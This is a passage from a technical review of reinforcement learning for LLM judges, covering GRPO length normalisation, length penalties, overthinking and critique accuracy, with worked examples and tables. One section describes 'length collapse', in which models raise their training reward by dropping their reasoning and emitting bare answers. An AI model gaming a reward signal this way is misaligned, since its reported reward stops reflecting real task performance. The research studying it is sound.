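In their setup, a problem requires K successful steps. On each turn the model does one of three things. It can attempt a step, which succeeds with probability p independently of earlier attempts. It can idle, which covers rechecking and rephrasing. Or it can stop and answer. If T is the number of turns and n the number of successful steps, training maximises

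J = P(n ≥ K) − λ·E[T]

where E[T] is the expected number of turns and λ is the price of each one. An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero. The theorem states that no strategy with a finite expected length is then optimal.

The proof takes any strategy with a finite expected length. Such a strategy makes some finite number of attempts, M, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^M, so it sometimes stops without a solution. Now change the strategy so that whenever it would stop too early, the model keeps attempting steps until it has K successes. The modified strategy succeeds with probability 1, so it beats the original.

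The modified strategy relies on the model knowing how many steps have succeeded. A model that knows this can attempt steps until it has K successes and then stop. It always succeeds, and it takes K/p turns on average, or six turns when K = 3 and p = 0.5. This strategy is optimal and finite, so the theorem is false as stated. The theorem holds only when the decision to stop can't depend on whether the steps have succeeded, because each further attempt then adds a little to the chance of success and no finite length is enough.

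Judges probably face both situations. In the Schrödinger comparison, a judge can recognise that it is finished once it has found the wrong term. With two friendly dinner suggestions, nothing shows it that the evaluation is complete, so the argument for continuing is stronger, provided that further thought helps at all. The theorem also assumes that progress is never lost, so it doesn't cover harmful overthinking, in which a judge talks itself out of a correct verdict. A real judge that never stopped would never give a verdict, and so would receive no reward.

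A correct critique gets the same reward whether it is short or padded, so other parts of the training must determine its length, including how the algorithm averages over tokens.

### Dividing each output's loss by its length

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens within each output before averaging over the group, so every output has the same total weight regardless of length. Each token in an output with advantage A and length L gets a weight of A/L.

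Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this division encourages long wrong answers. Consider an invented group of eight critiques, six with the right verdict and two with the wrong one. As in the Schrödinger group, three quarters of the verdicts are right, so the advantages are again about +0.58 and −1.73. The weight on each token then depends on length:

| Verdict | Advantage | Weight per token, 400-token critique | Weight per token, 1,600-token critique |
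|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.58 | +0.00144 | +0.00036 |
| Wrong | −1.73 | −0.00433 | −0.00108 |

Each token of the long wrong critique gets only a quarter of the penalty on each token of the short one, so training does less to discourage what the judge wrote there, including any pointless rechecking. Dividing by length therefore favours longer critiques when the verdict is wrong. When the verdict is right, it favours shorter ones, because each token of the short critique gets four times as much reinforcement as each token of the long one.

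Samineni and colleagues looked for this pattern in Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with GRPO. Its wrong answers first got shorter and then grew substantially, while its right answers lengthened only slightly. When they trained the same model only on its right answers, their length stayed roughly constant.

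This suggests that the wrong answers are a source of growth. But the comparison changes which answers the model learns from and keeps the division by length unchanged, so it doesn't isolate the division's effect. There may also be a selection effect, because the puzzles a model still gets wrong as it improves tend to be harder and may call for longer answers. The model trained with GRPO solved 71 percent of the test puzzles and the one trained only on right answers solved 54 percent, so their remaining failures weren't equally hard.

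### Leaving out the division

Some developers use a version of GRPO that gives every token in the group equal weight before applying the advantages, so a wrong critique of 1,600 tokens receives four times the total penalty of one with 400. *CLIFF* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) works out how this affects critique length.

A model finishes an output by producing a special end token. An output of length L therefore contains L − 1 ordinary tokens and one end token. Making an ordinary token more likely makes it less likely that the model stops at that point, and making the end token more likely has the opposite effect. Han and colleagues count the advantage as positive pressure on length for each ordinary token and as negative pressure for the end token. For the whole group, the net pressure is

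Φ = Σ Aᵢ(Lᵢ − 1) − Σ Aᵢ = Σ AᵢLᵢ − 2 Σ Aᵢ = Σ AᵢLᵢ

The last step works because the advantages in a group add up to zero. When every reward is 1 or 0, the formula simplifies to

Φ = G·σ·(average length of right outputs − average length of wrong outputs)

where G is the number of outputs and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Positive pressure makes outputs longer and negative pressure makes them shorter.

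In the group of eight, σ is 0.433 and G·σ is 3.46. If the six right critiques have 700 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 400 and 1,600 (an average of 1,000), the pressure is 3.46 × (700 − 1,000), or about −1,040, so training shortens the critiques. If the right critiques had 1,200 tokens each, the pressure would be about +690 and training would lengthen the critiques.

Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever relationship between length and correctness the model's outputs already have. In their derivation, they assume that every output reaches its end token. Outputs that hit the length cap usually earn no reward, which adds pressure against extreme length.

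Responses grew longer in Han and colleagues' own GRPO run on maths problems, although the formula seems to predict that they should shorten, since wrong answers are often longer than right ones. The formula can still explain the growth because it compares answers to the same problem. Hard problems may make wrong answers longer across a whole test set, while longer attempts at the same hard problem are still right more often.

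### How the two results fit together

Samineni and colleagues predict that wrong answers will grow, while Han and colleagues predict growth only when right answers are the longer ones. They are analysing different versions of the loss, and Han and colleagues' method of counting shows how the versions are related. With the division, each token has a weight of Aᵢ/Lᵢ, so the pressure on length becomes

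Φ = Σ (Aᵢ/Lᵢ)(Lᵢ − 2) = −2 Σ Aᵢ/Lᵢ

Neither paper does this calculation, but the result closely resembles the earlier one, with length again moving towards that of the right outputs. The difference is that the division makes the comparison use harmonic means, which very long outputs barely affect, instead of ordinary averages. For wrong critiques of 400 and 1,600 tokens, the ordinary average is 1,000 and the harmonic mean is 640.

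If the right critiques have 700 tokens, critiques get shorter without the division, because 700 is less than 1,000, and longer with it, because 700 is more than 640.

However, the push to lengthen is more than a thousand times weaker than the push to shorten once both losses are averaged over the group in their usual ways. By this estimate, the division's main effect is that long, rambling wrong critiques no longer do much to reduce length. The estimate is rough because it treats every token as an equally likely place to stop, while a real critique has few natural stopping points.

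*Ring-Zero* attributes its growing responses to the version without the division, because that version gives more total credit to longer outputs. The same reasoning complicates this explanation, since the version also gives a larger total penalty to longer outputs that are wrong. By Han and colleagues' formula, responses grow only if the right outputs are longer on average.

Easy questions can't cause the growth by themselves either, because when every answer in a group is right, the advantages are all zero. More likely, the model learned to write at length on hard problems and then did the same on easy ones. If so, a judge trained on a mixture of difficult maths and simple chat comparisons could learn to do this too, but none of the judges' curves separates easy comparisons from hard ones.

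It's also unclear which version of the loss each judge was trained with. RM-R1's published formula includes the division. JudgeLRM's formula treats each judgment as a single unit, with no sum over tokens, so it doesn't show whether the division was used. A published formula also may not match the software. RM-R1 and J1 were both built on verl, an open-source training library, and Han and colleagues used code based on the same library to train without the division.

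### Why judging may give a weaker signal than maths

A judge that must choose between two answers will be right about half the time by guessing, while a guess at a maths answer is almost always wrong. This difference should weaken the link between length and reward in judging, but that is an inference from the formula, and none of the experiments above tests it.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task. Four are careful, take 800 tokens and reach the right result. The other four are 200-token guesses. On a maths problem all four guesses fail, while on a pairwise comparison two of them succeed:

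| Task | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Average length, right / wrong | Pressure on length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 4 careful | 4 guesses | 800 / 200 | 8 × 0.5 × 600 = +2,400 |
| Pairwise comparison | 4 careful, 2 guesses | 2 guesses | 600 / 200 | 8 × 0.433 × 400 ≈ +1,390 |

The careful attempts are equally useful in both tasks, but the lucky guesses reduce the pressure towards longer outputs by about 40 percent and make it noisier. With four guesses in the group, all four will be right one time in sixteen, and then the judge learns nothing about length from that comparison.

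Lucky guesses also weaken the pressure to shorten critiques. If the 800-token critiques were padding that led to a coin-flip verdict, half of them would still earn the full reward. This suggests that length depends more on other influences in judges than in maths models, such as the prompt, the starting model and the KL penalty, so judges could write either more or less than maths models. J1's plateau near 500 tokens fits this account, but J1 could also have learned how much text its comparisons needed.

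Pointwise training also adds noise to the reward. The pointwise J1 judges the two answers in separate runs that share one reward, so a careful critique of one answer can go unrewarded when the other answer gets a bad score.

Developers could test this account by recording the length of each critique alongside the reward that a GRPO run already computes. For each group, they could compare the average length of right and wrong critiques and check whether the gap predicts how length changes over the following steps. They could also do this separately for maths pairs and chat pairs, since the value of a longer critique is likely to differ most between the two.

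## Do longer critiques give better verdicts?

Longer critiques give better verdicts on average. In two experiments that raised a trained judge's token limit step by step, accuracy rose with the limit. Comparisons between judges with and without a critique suggest that most of the gain comes from maths, code and other cases that a judge can settle by working through them. On chat, accuracy usually changes by a few points, rising in some experiments and falling in others.

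### Raising the token limit

For RM-R1, Chen and colleagues trained five judges from the 14B DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen, changing only the maximum number of tokens each could write: 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192. Each judge had the same limit in training and testing. Average accuracy across RewardBench, RM-Bench and a third benchmark, RMB, rose clearly with the limit.

Matching the limits gives the judge a chance to adapt. A critique that overruns 512 tokens never reaches a verdict, so it earns −1, and GRPO pushes the judge towards critiques that fit. The design still puts the 512-token judge at a slight disadvantage, which may partly explain why it scored worse. Its starting model had learned to reason at length, so many of its early critiques probably overran, and it learned nothing from groups in which all of them did.

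Raising the token limit also doesn't necessarily make critiques longer. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the critiques of the 32B version of this judge at about 900 tokens on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench. If the 14B judge writes about as much, a limit of 512 would cut short most of its critiques, while raising the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 would affect very few. The experiment is therefore good evidence that 512 tokens are too few for this judge, but much weaker evidence about whether a 4,000-token critique is too long.

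*Reward Reasoning Model* describes a simpler method, tested on trained judges of 7B, 14B and 32B. The researchers stopped each critique at a set limit and left only a little room for the verdict, so that the judge couldn't continue reasoning there. Accuracy on RewardBench rose with the limit at all three sizes.

This comes close to the thought experiment that defined overthinking, in which we stop a critique after n tokens and force a verdict. If these judges often abandoned correct verdicts as they kept reasoning, accuracy should have peaked and then fallen as the token limit grew. Accuracy kept rising, so it showed no sign of harmful overthinking on average, at least on RewardBench and within the limits tested.

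But cutting a judge off is a weak test of how much text judging requires, because any drop in accuracy could come from the interruption rather than from having less text. RRM-32B's critiques often compare the answers and recheck earlier conclusions several times, so a critique stopped partway may end on an objection that the next few sentences would have answered. A judge trained to be brief could go straight to the difference between the answers, as in the Schrödinger pair, where one word determines the verdict.

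### What an average can hide

Both experiments report averages. RewardBench's overall score gives its four categories equal weight. If a higher limit added six points in Reasoning and took one point from each of the other three, the overall score would rise by 0.75 points. A chart of that score would show longer critiques helping, even though they made the judge worse in three of the four categories.

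*Reward Reasoning Model* includes a control, DirectJudge, that gives its verdict without a critique. The table compares DirectJudge with RRM by category, converting the differences into approximate numbers of test pairs.

| RewardBench category | 7B: direct / reasoning | Difference in pairs | 32B: direct / reasoning | Difference in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (358 pairs) | 86.0 / 87.7 | +6 | 96.1 / 94.7 | −5 |
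| Chat Hard (456) | 69.7 / 70.4 | +3 | 85.1 / 81.1 | −18 |
| Safety (740) | 85.5 / 80.7 | −36 | 89.5 / 90.7 | +9 |
| Reasoning (1,431) | 79.5 / 90.0 | +150 | 90.9 / 98.3 | +106 |

To tell which of these could be noise, we need to know how often the two judges disagree, since pairs they agree on don't affect the difference between their scores. As a rule of thumb, if two equally good judges disagree on D pairs, one will rarely lead by more than 2√D pairs by chance.

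The gains in Reasoning are far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the five chat pairs that the 32B judge lost and the small gains in the table.

The gap of 18 pairs on Chat Hard at 32B is borderline. If the two judges' mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 128 pairs, and chance could produce a lead of up to 23. But judges tend to make mistakes on the same pairs, which would lower the number of disagreements. With fewer than about 80, a gap of 18 would be hard to attribute to chance.

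The 7B judge's loss of 36 safety pairs is probably real, because even unrelated mistakes would rarely produce a gap above 29. But the 32B judge lost nothing on safety, and the 7B judge lost nothing on hard chat. If writing a critique harmed one kind of judgment in particular, we'd expect both sizes to do worse in the same category. The mismatch could come from the two sizes' different training mixtures or from ordinary variation between training runs.

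The researchers also had RRM-32B write 16 critiques for each pair and take a majority vote. This raised its chat score from 94.7 to 96.1 percent, level with DirectJudge, but raised its hard-chat score only from 81.1 to 81.4 percent. Voting cancels errors that vary from one critique to the next, so its chat deficit against DirectJudge looks like random variation. On hard chat, the judge seems to repeat the same mistakes across critiques. Some of these may be disagreements with doubtful labels, since GPT-4 chose some of the Chat Hard labels.

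The PandaLM results also give no sign that critiques hurt subjective judgments. The reasoning judge agreed with the human labels more often than DirectJudge at both model sizes: 72.9 percent against 70.3 at 7B, and 78.8 against 76.7 at 32B. Each gap is small enough to be chance.

### Chat scores and example critiques

RM-R1's 32B ablation, which adds the parts of the training recipe one at a time, shows a chat loss of a different kind.

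| Recipe | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 |
| With rubrics and task sorting | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 |
| Full recipe, with example critiques | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |

With reinforcement learning alone, the model judged about 116 more reasoning pairs and 33 more hard-chat pairs correctly than the untrained model, but about 12 fewer easy chat pairs. A loss of 12 is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce. But all three versions without example critiques scored 10 to 13 pairs below the untrained model on easy chat, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The full recipe came within two pairs of the untrained model.

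These results are only indirect evidence about length, because they compare training recipes rather than critiques of different lengths. If anything, they are evidence against length as the cause of the drop in chat accuracy. In the 14B training curves, only the judge trained to imitate example critiques was writing long critiques when reinforcement learning began. If the 32B judges behaved similarly, the recipe that started with longer critiques was the one that kept its chat accuracy. Critique quality may be a better explanation, since the judge that praised a list of sickle-cell symptoms for being well organised was also trained without example critiques.

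Chen and colleagues also trained two 32B judges on the same set of about 9,000 comparisons, without any reinforcement learning. One learned to output only the verdict, while the other learned to write the stronger models' critiques first. The judge with critiques was barely ahead on RewardBench, at 89.0 percent against 88.8, and led by 1.5 points on RM-Bench. Its largest lead, 72.0 against 66.9, was on RMB, which tests whether replies are helpful and harmless, so a critique can help considerably on ordinary requests too. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing at greater length, because the critiques also contain knowledge from Claude and o3 that a bare verdict doesn't convey.

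### Paying for length

In experiments with JudgeLRM, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by rewarding longer critiques. They added 0.2 to the reward for any critique longer than 120 tokens and subtracted 1.0 for any that hit the token limit. The judge's F1 score on PandaLM fell from 75.05 to 71.34, and they concluded that encouraging verbosity doesn't help judging.

Judging by the other numbers, the problem seems narrower. Agreement with the human labels stayed at 78.28 percent, so the judge got just as many comparisons right. F1 combines precision (how often a label is right when the judge gives it) with recall (the share of cases with that label that the judge finds). Precision rose from 74.90 to 75.81, while recall fell from 75.74 to 69.19.

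Recall can fall while agreement stays the same if the recall score is an average over the three possible labels: first answer better, second answer better, and tie. Ties would then count for a third of the score, though they make up only about a tenth of the test set. Suppose the other two labels are equally common and their recall changed by equal amounts. The reported figures then imply that recall fell by about 25 points on ties and rose by about three points on each of the other two labels. On this reading, the judge with the bonus missed about 25 more of the 100 or so ties but got about as many more of the other cases right. This wouldn't be a general decline in judgment, though it may matter to a developer who needs the judge to identify ties.

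The threshold is also too low for the experiment to show much about long critiques. It is 120 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, and a critique of 121 tokens gets the same bonus as one of 1,900. Once every critique in a group passes the threshold, the bonus has no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. The experiment mainly tests a small incentive against very short critiques, combined with a larger penalty for running out of space.

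JudgeLRM provides better evidence, breaking down its PandaLM results by type of request. The baseline is a judge that was fine-tuned on the same data and gives its scores before any explanation. A language model rated how much reasoning each comparison needed, from 1 to 10, and those rated 5 or higher counted as needing reasoning.

| Type of request | Comparisons | Share needing reasoning | Gain in F1 from critique-first judging |
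|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 105 | 6.7% | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.5% | +1.7 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.5% | +2.3 |
| Everyday life | 190 | 24.2% | +4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.7% | +4.5 |

Each gain could be due to chance with so few comparisons, but five random gains would fall in this exact order only once in 120 times. The two judges also differ in training method, so the critique may not account for all of the improvement.

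The ratings themselves are unreliable. In one printed example, two answers to the equation x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 give x = 2 and x = 0. The rater gave the comparison a 3, classing it as needing no reasoning, because checking the answers is "straightforward". The rater then stated that x = 2 is correct, a mistake that a calculation would have caught, since substituting 2 gives −20. The real solution is 4, so both answers are wrong, and all three human annotators called a tie.

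### One judge with and without a critique

Two experiments from 2026 compare a single trained judge's verdicts with and without a critique, which removes many of the differences between separately trained models. Neither experiment varies the critique's length incrementally.

In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen3 models to give a verdict as their first token. They then used GRPO to train the same models to write a critique when the prompt ended with the word "tie", so adding or omitting that word switches the critique on or off.

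| Test | 4B: without / with critique | 8B: without / with critique |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench maths | 73.1 / 87.2 | 75.7 / 89.4 |
| RM-Bench code | 61.8 / 65.9 | 64.9 / 75.8 |
| RM-Bench safety | 92.1 / 93.4 | 93.1 / 94.5 |
| RM-Bench chat | 75.8 / 76.6 | 82.7 / 83.9 |
| JudgeBench reasoning | 66.8 / 77.0 | 58.6 / 77.6 |
| JudgeBench knowledge | 63.6 / 58.0 | 62.6 / 61.9 |
| RewardBench Chat | 90.9 / 93.9 | 88.1 / 94.4 |
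| RewardBench Chat Hard | 78.2 / 80.3 | 84.2 / 85.0 |

The critique raises scores most in maths and reasoning and barely changes them on RM-Bench chat, which fits the earlier results. The exception is RewardBench's easy chat pairs, where it raised the 8B judge's score by 6.3 points, or about 23 pairs. In the same category, RM-R1's score fell and RRM-32B's didn't improve. Without a critique, the 8B judge scored unusually low on these pairs, below the 4B judge, so it had more room to improve.

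The knowledge questions have right answers, but a judge that doesn't know a fact can't derive it by writing more. The 4B judge's loss of 5.6 points on these questions could still be chance, because the test was so small. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in general reasoning models prompted to judge, with the strongest gains in maths and coding and limited or negative ones in safety and knowledge. Whether a critique helps probably depends on whether the judge can verify the answer by its own work, not just on whether the answer can be checked.

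Wu and colleagues also counted how often the critique changed the 8B judge's result. On RewardBench, with each pair judged in both orders, the critique mode corrected 671 of the fast mode's errors and introduced 402 new ones. On JudgeBench, it corrected 180 and introduced 127. They suggest that the new errors may come from overthinking.

The counts could arise even if the critique never overturned a correct fast verdict. On RewardBench, the fast mode was right 87.6 percent of the time and the critique mode was wrong 7.9 percent of the time. Two independent judges with those accuracies would produce about 0.876 × 0.079 × 5,970 ≈ 410 cases in which the first is right and the second wrong, close to the 402 observed. For JudgeBench, the same calculation gives 126, against 127 observed. The critique also doesn't start from a fast verdict that it could overturn, because the word "tie" takes that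 verdict's place.

CAMEL, the judge from Zhu and colleagues, outputs a first verdict in a single token, writes a brief reflection, and then gives a final verdict. In reinforcement learning, each comparison appears twice, once with A imposed as the first verdict and once with B, so the judge has to learn both to confirm and to revise. Always reflecting raised accuracy from 90.5 to 92.8 percent on RewardBench, from 74.8 to 84.2 on RM-Bench and from 65.2 to 71.6 on JudgeBench. Some reflections may well have changed correct verdicts to wrong ones, but more of them corrected wrong ones, even on RewardBench, the easiest of the three benchmarks.

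### The kind of critique matters too

Two critiques of equal length can judge answers in quite different ways. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built training sets from two kinds of critique. For a broad critique, they sampled several critiques of the same pair of answers and merged their criteria into one list. For a deep critique, they had a model solve the task first and then judge the answers against its solution on at most about three criteria. They trained 8B judges to imitate broad critiques, deep critiques, or a mixture that used broad ones for preference tasks and deep ones for tasks with correct answers. They then trained the judges by reinforcement learning with a reward that depended only on the verdict. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks, including RewardBench and RM-Bench.

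| Critiques imitated | Preference tasks: before / after reinforcement learning | Correctness tasks: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2 / 68.9 | 72.2 / 76.4 |
| Broad | 69.3 / 71.0 | 70.2 / 71.5 |
| Deep | 65.9 / 71.0 | 72.8 / 77.7 |
| Mixture | 70.0 / 72.6 | 73.5 / 78.7 |

A broad critique is probably longer than an ordinary one, since it merges several critiques. Yet after reinforcement learning, the broad judge scored 4.9 points lower than the ordinary judge on correctness tasks. One plausible reason is that extra criteria reduce the weight given to correctness. A wrong proof may be clearer, friendlier and more detailed than a correct one, which gives a judge that also lists those qualities reasons to prefer the wrong proof.

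Deep critiques initially lowered scores on preference judgments by 2.3 points compared with ordinary critiques. After reinforcement learning, they raised scores by 2.1 points. As with RM-R1's chat scores, the loss depended on how developers trained the judge, and further training removed it while the judge continued to write critiques.

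## Can training limit critique length without losing accuracy?

Training can make critiques much shorter with little or no loss of accuracy, but only up to a point. In two 2026 experiments on models that judge or verify, a mild length penalty mostly removed critiques that ran out of time or never finished. Stronger pressure to be brief made the models less accurate, especially on cases that need long computation.

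Outcome-only rewards do not penalize extra text, but adding a simple length penalty in GRPO can train a model to avoid correct answers or to stop reasoning altogether.

### Penalising correct answers

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, illustrate the first problem with six answers to one question. They use a penalty devised by Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette, which *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) writes as

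R = 1 − α · sigmoid((ℓ − mean) / std) for a right answer, and R = 0 for a wrong one

Here ℓ is the answer's length, and the mean and standard deviation describe the lengths of the correct answers to the same question. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The example uses α = 1.

| Answer | Length | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
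|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | +1.58 |
| Right | 2,500 | 1 | +1 | 0.60 | +1.15 |
| Right | 4,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Three wrong | 2,800 to 3,800 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |

With the penalty, the group's mean reward is 0.255. The longest right answer earns 0.20, so its advantage is negative and training makes it less likely. (The paper gives −0.17, which follows from dividing by G − 1 in the standard deviation.)

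The wrong answers help the longest right answer by lowering the mean, although Li, Chen and colleagues blame interference from them. Without the wrong answers, the mean would be 0.51 and the longest right answer would be much further below it. Three more wrong answers would lower the mean to 0.17, and the longest right answer would be above it again.

The same point applies to an argument by Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*. They consider a simpler penalty, in which a right answer earns 1 − γℓ and a wrong one earns 0. If p is the share of right answers and L their average length, a right answer's reward minus the group mean is

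(1 − p) − γ(ℓ − pL)

They conclude that wrong answers lower the length standard from L to pL, so right answers pay too much. But the expression can be rearranged as

(1 − p)(1 − γL) − γ(ℓ − L)

This form compares the length of each right answer with L, the average length of right answers, and gives every right answer a bonus of (1 − p)(1 − γL). The penalty does harm by shrinking that bonus, which would otherwise be 1 − p. The bonus also approaches zero as p approaches 1. This matters for pairwise judges because lucky guesses should often produce groups in which most verdicts are right.

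How often the reversal happens depends on the penalty's strength. When Li, Chen and colleagues trained models with Arora and Zanette's penalty, they tried values of α no higher than 0.2. A right answer then earns at least 0.8, and in their groups of eight, its reward can fall below the mean only if all eight answers are right. Yet the penalty lowered a 7B model's performance by 7.1 percent while shortening its answers by 38 percent. The loss may have come from groups in which every answer was right, because length alone determines the advantages there.

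GRPO makes such groups a bigger problem because it divides by the standard deviation. This turns even tiny differences in length penalty into full-sized advantages, so weakening the penalty doesn't help. The same division enlarges the effect of JudgeLRM's smaller reward terms. Both of the 2026 experiments on judges and verifiers leave out this division.

### Collapse

A length penalty can also remove the reasoning entirely. Many penalties have the additive form R + λS, where S is higher for shorter outputs. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that a model can then raise its reward by writing less, whether or not its answer is right. In their experiments, additive penalties lowered the task reward at every λ tested, and one, from the model Kimi k1.5, made training collapse.

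In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe "length collapse", in which outputs shrink drastically while the training reward keeps rising. They trained Llama3.1-8B on maths problems with an added length reward that follows a cosine curve. Its outputs averaged 9.1 tokens and its average accuracy was 9.5 percent, compared with 697 tokens and 15.9 percent with ordinary GRPO. In an example from another model, the whole output is a correct final answer in a box, with no reasoning.

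Collapse lowered accuracy less when the model could more easily guess the answer. On the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy was 10.0 percent instead of 28.8. On GPQA, it was 25.8 percent instead of 31.3, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among each question's four options.

A judge could therefore lose even less reward by dropping its critique. DirectJudge did well on RewardBench's easy chat pairs without writing a critique, so a judge rewarded for brevity would gain almost nothing there by writing one. This is only an inference, and one result counts against it. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Flawed Fictions, a yes-or-no task about whether a story contains a plot hole. A penalty of 0.5 × length / maximum length, with no reward for outputs that hit the limit, made the model more accurate and more concise.

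A second reward that favours longer text can also prevent collapse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, the reward for reasoning quality came with longer text, and adding a length term of 1 − length / L, where L is a fixed reference length, stopped this growth. A similar balance might help judges such as STEP-GRM, which are rewarded for the content of their critiques.

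Another option is a hard limit, with no reward for any output that exceeds it. *DLER* (2025) found that this wastes much of the early training. For about half of the prompts, all 16 outputs earned zero, so the model learned nothing from them. Most of the remaining prompts were easy ones the model could already solve within the limit.

### Repairs tested on solvers and chatbots

Researchers have proposed several repairs, but tested the ones below on models that solve problems or chat, not on judges.

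Arora and Zanette's formula already contains the simplest repair, which is to apply the length term only to right answers. A wrong answer then gains nothing by being short. Wang and colleagues do the same with a measure of conciseness in place of a token count:

R′ = R · [1 + α · c · (s + d)]

R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is a conciseness score from a separately trained model. The term s shrinks during training, while d is larger for questions the model usually gets right. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method raised average accuracy from 39.3 to 42.5 percent and cut average length from 745 to 597 tokens. The scoring model gives lower scores for extra verification, which could be a problem when training a judge, whose job is to verify.

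Li, Lou and colleagues extend the idea to rewards that aren't just right or wrong, such as a reward model's score for a chat reply. They multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

R′ = R / (1 + α · ℓ / average length in the group)

They set α to 0.33 after looking for the largest value at which a top-scoring output of average length almost never gets a negative advantage. On the AIME 2024 competition, their 7B model scored 60.1 percent with 7,923 tokens per answer, compared with 57.1 percent and 11,079 tokens with ordinary GRPO. The method also stopped a chat model's replies from doubling in length. Some right answers can still get a negative advantage, because when 15 of 16 outputs are right, the longer ones may fall below the group's mean reward.

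The third approach separates the length signal from the correctness signal. Li, Chen and colleagues replace GRPO's advantages with an objective that makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Length affects only the weights of the right answers:

weight = exp(s/λ) / average of exp(s/λ) over the right answers, with s = 1 − ℓ/C

C is the maximum length, and a smaller λ favours short answers more strongly. With C = 8,000 and λ = 0.1, the three right answers in the table would get weights of about 1.86, 0.99 and 0.15. The longest one contributes little, but training never penalises it. This method shortened a 7B model's answers by 51 percent with a 2.6 percent loss in performance. The loss was larger on harder problems.

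Peng and colleagues calculate separate advantages for correctness and length, then combine them as A = A_correct − β · A_length. They compare the length of each right answer only with other right answers, then multiply the result by p, the share of answers that are right. The pressure to be brief is therefore stronger on easier problems. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a 1.5B model trained without a length penalty reached 85.1 percent accuracy with answers of 1,921 tokens. A plain length penalty cut answers to 421 tokens but lowered accuracy to 76.1 percent, while their method cut answers to 1,211 tokens and kept accuracy at 85.0 percent.

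These repairs may protect judges less than maths solvers, because they rely on short guesses usually being wrong. Suppose half the outputs in a group are 1,000-token critiques that reach the right verdict 90 percent of the time, and the other half are bare 10-token verdicts. Under Li, Lou and colleagues' formula with α = 0.33, the bare verdicts receive a higher average reward if they are right more than about 55 percent of the time. A guessed maths answer would never be right nearly that often. p is also a good guide to the difficulty of a maths problem but a poorer one for judging, because a judge guessing between two answers would have a p of about 0.5 on even the hardest pair. Developers would need to recalibrate both methods for judging.

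### A penalty for code judges

*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on trained judges. Its judge, ARBITER, receives a competitive-programming problem and one candidate program. It can run code before giving a verdict. If it rejects the program, it also submits code that generates an input meant to make the program fail. A correct rejection earns at most 0.25 out of 1.0 unless that input breaks the program.

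The length penalty subtracts 0.6 from an attempt's reward, but only under three conditions:

- The attempt earned at least 0.9.
- At least a quarter of the group shares the top reward.
- The attempt is longer than the upper quartile of the top-scoring attempts.

The penalty therefore doesn't apply to failed attempts or to rare successes on hard programs. Suppose eight of 16 attempts earn 1.0 and the other eight earn 0.2. The penalty lowers the two longest successes to 0.4, which is below the new group mean of 0.525, so training now discourages them. The same reversal occurs in the table of six answers, but here it affects only the longest successes, and the judge can still learn from the others.

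Deng and colleagues also applied the penalty in only three phases of 20 training steps each, switching it on by hand when the reward levelled off.

Two runs continued from the same checkpoint, one with length-penalty phases and one without. Without the penalty, the median response grew from 22,600 to 29,500 tokens over 50 steps, and the share of aborted attempts, nearly all of them timeouts, rose from 13.6 to 26.6 percent. The run with the penalty had shorter responses and fewer timeouts, and its reward didn't fall late in training as the other run's did. Training excluded timed-out attempts instead of giving them zero reward, which may be why the unpenalised judge didn't learn to avoid them.

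The judge's verdicts also got worse in the unpenalised run. Over 100 steps, verdict accuracy fell from 74.8 to 57.8 percent, although success at finding failing inputs barely changed, from 59.8 to 60.9 percent. On faulty programs, aborted attempts rose from 4.5 to 17.7 percent and wrong acceptances fell from 17.7 to 11.3 percent, a net increase in error of only about seven points. Much of the 17-point fall therefore probably came from correct programs that the judge rejected or ran out of time on. That would make sense, because the judge can stop searching once it finds a failing input, and a correct program has none.

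This is strong evidence that excessive length can hurt a judge that works under a time limit. It's weaker evidence of harmful overthinking in the strict sense, because a judge can time out without changing a correct verdict to a wrong one.

Deng and colleagues also tried applying the penalty at every step. Mean reward and success at finding failing inputs both peaked when the median length had fallen from 25,900 to 17,200 tokens. When the median fell further to 12,900, success dropped from 62.3 to 59.1 percent and mean reward from 0.777 to 0.755. Aborted attempts were down to 1.1 percent by then, so there was little wasted time left to save. The judge also took a median of seven turns instead of ten, which suggests that it was cutting back on useful testing. The 3.2-point drop in success could be partly chance, but mean reward and the number of turns also fell.

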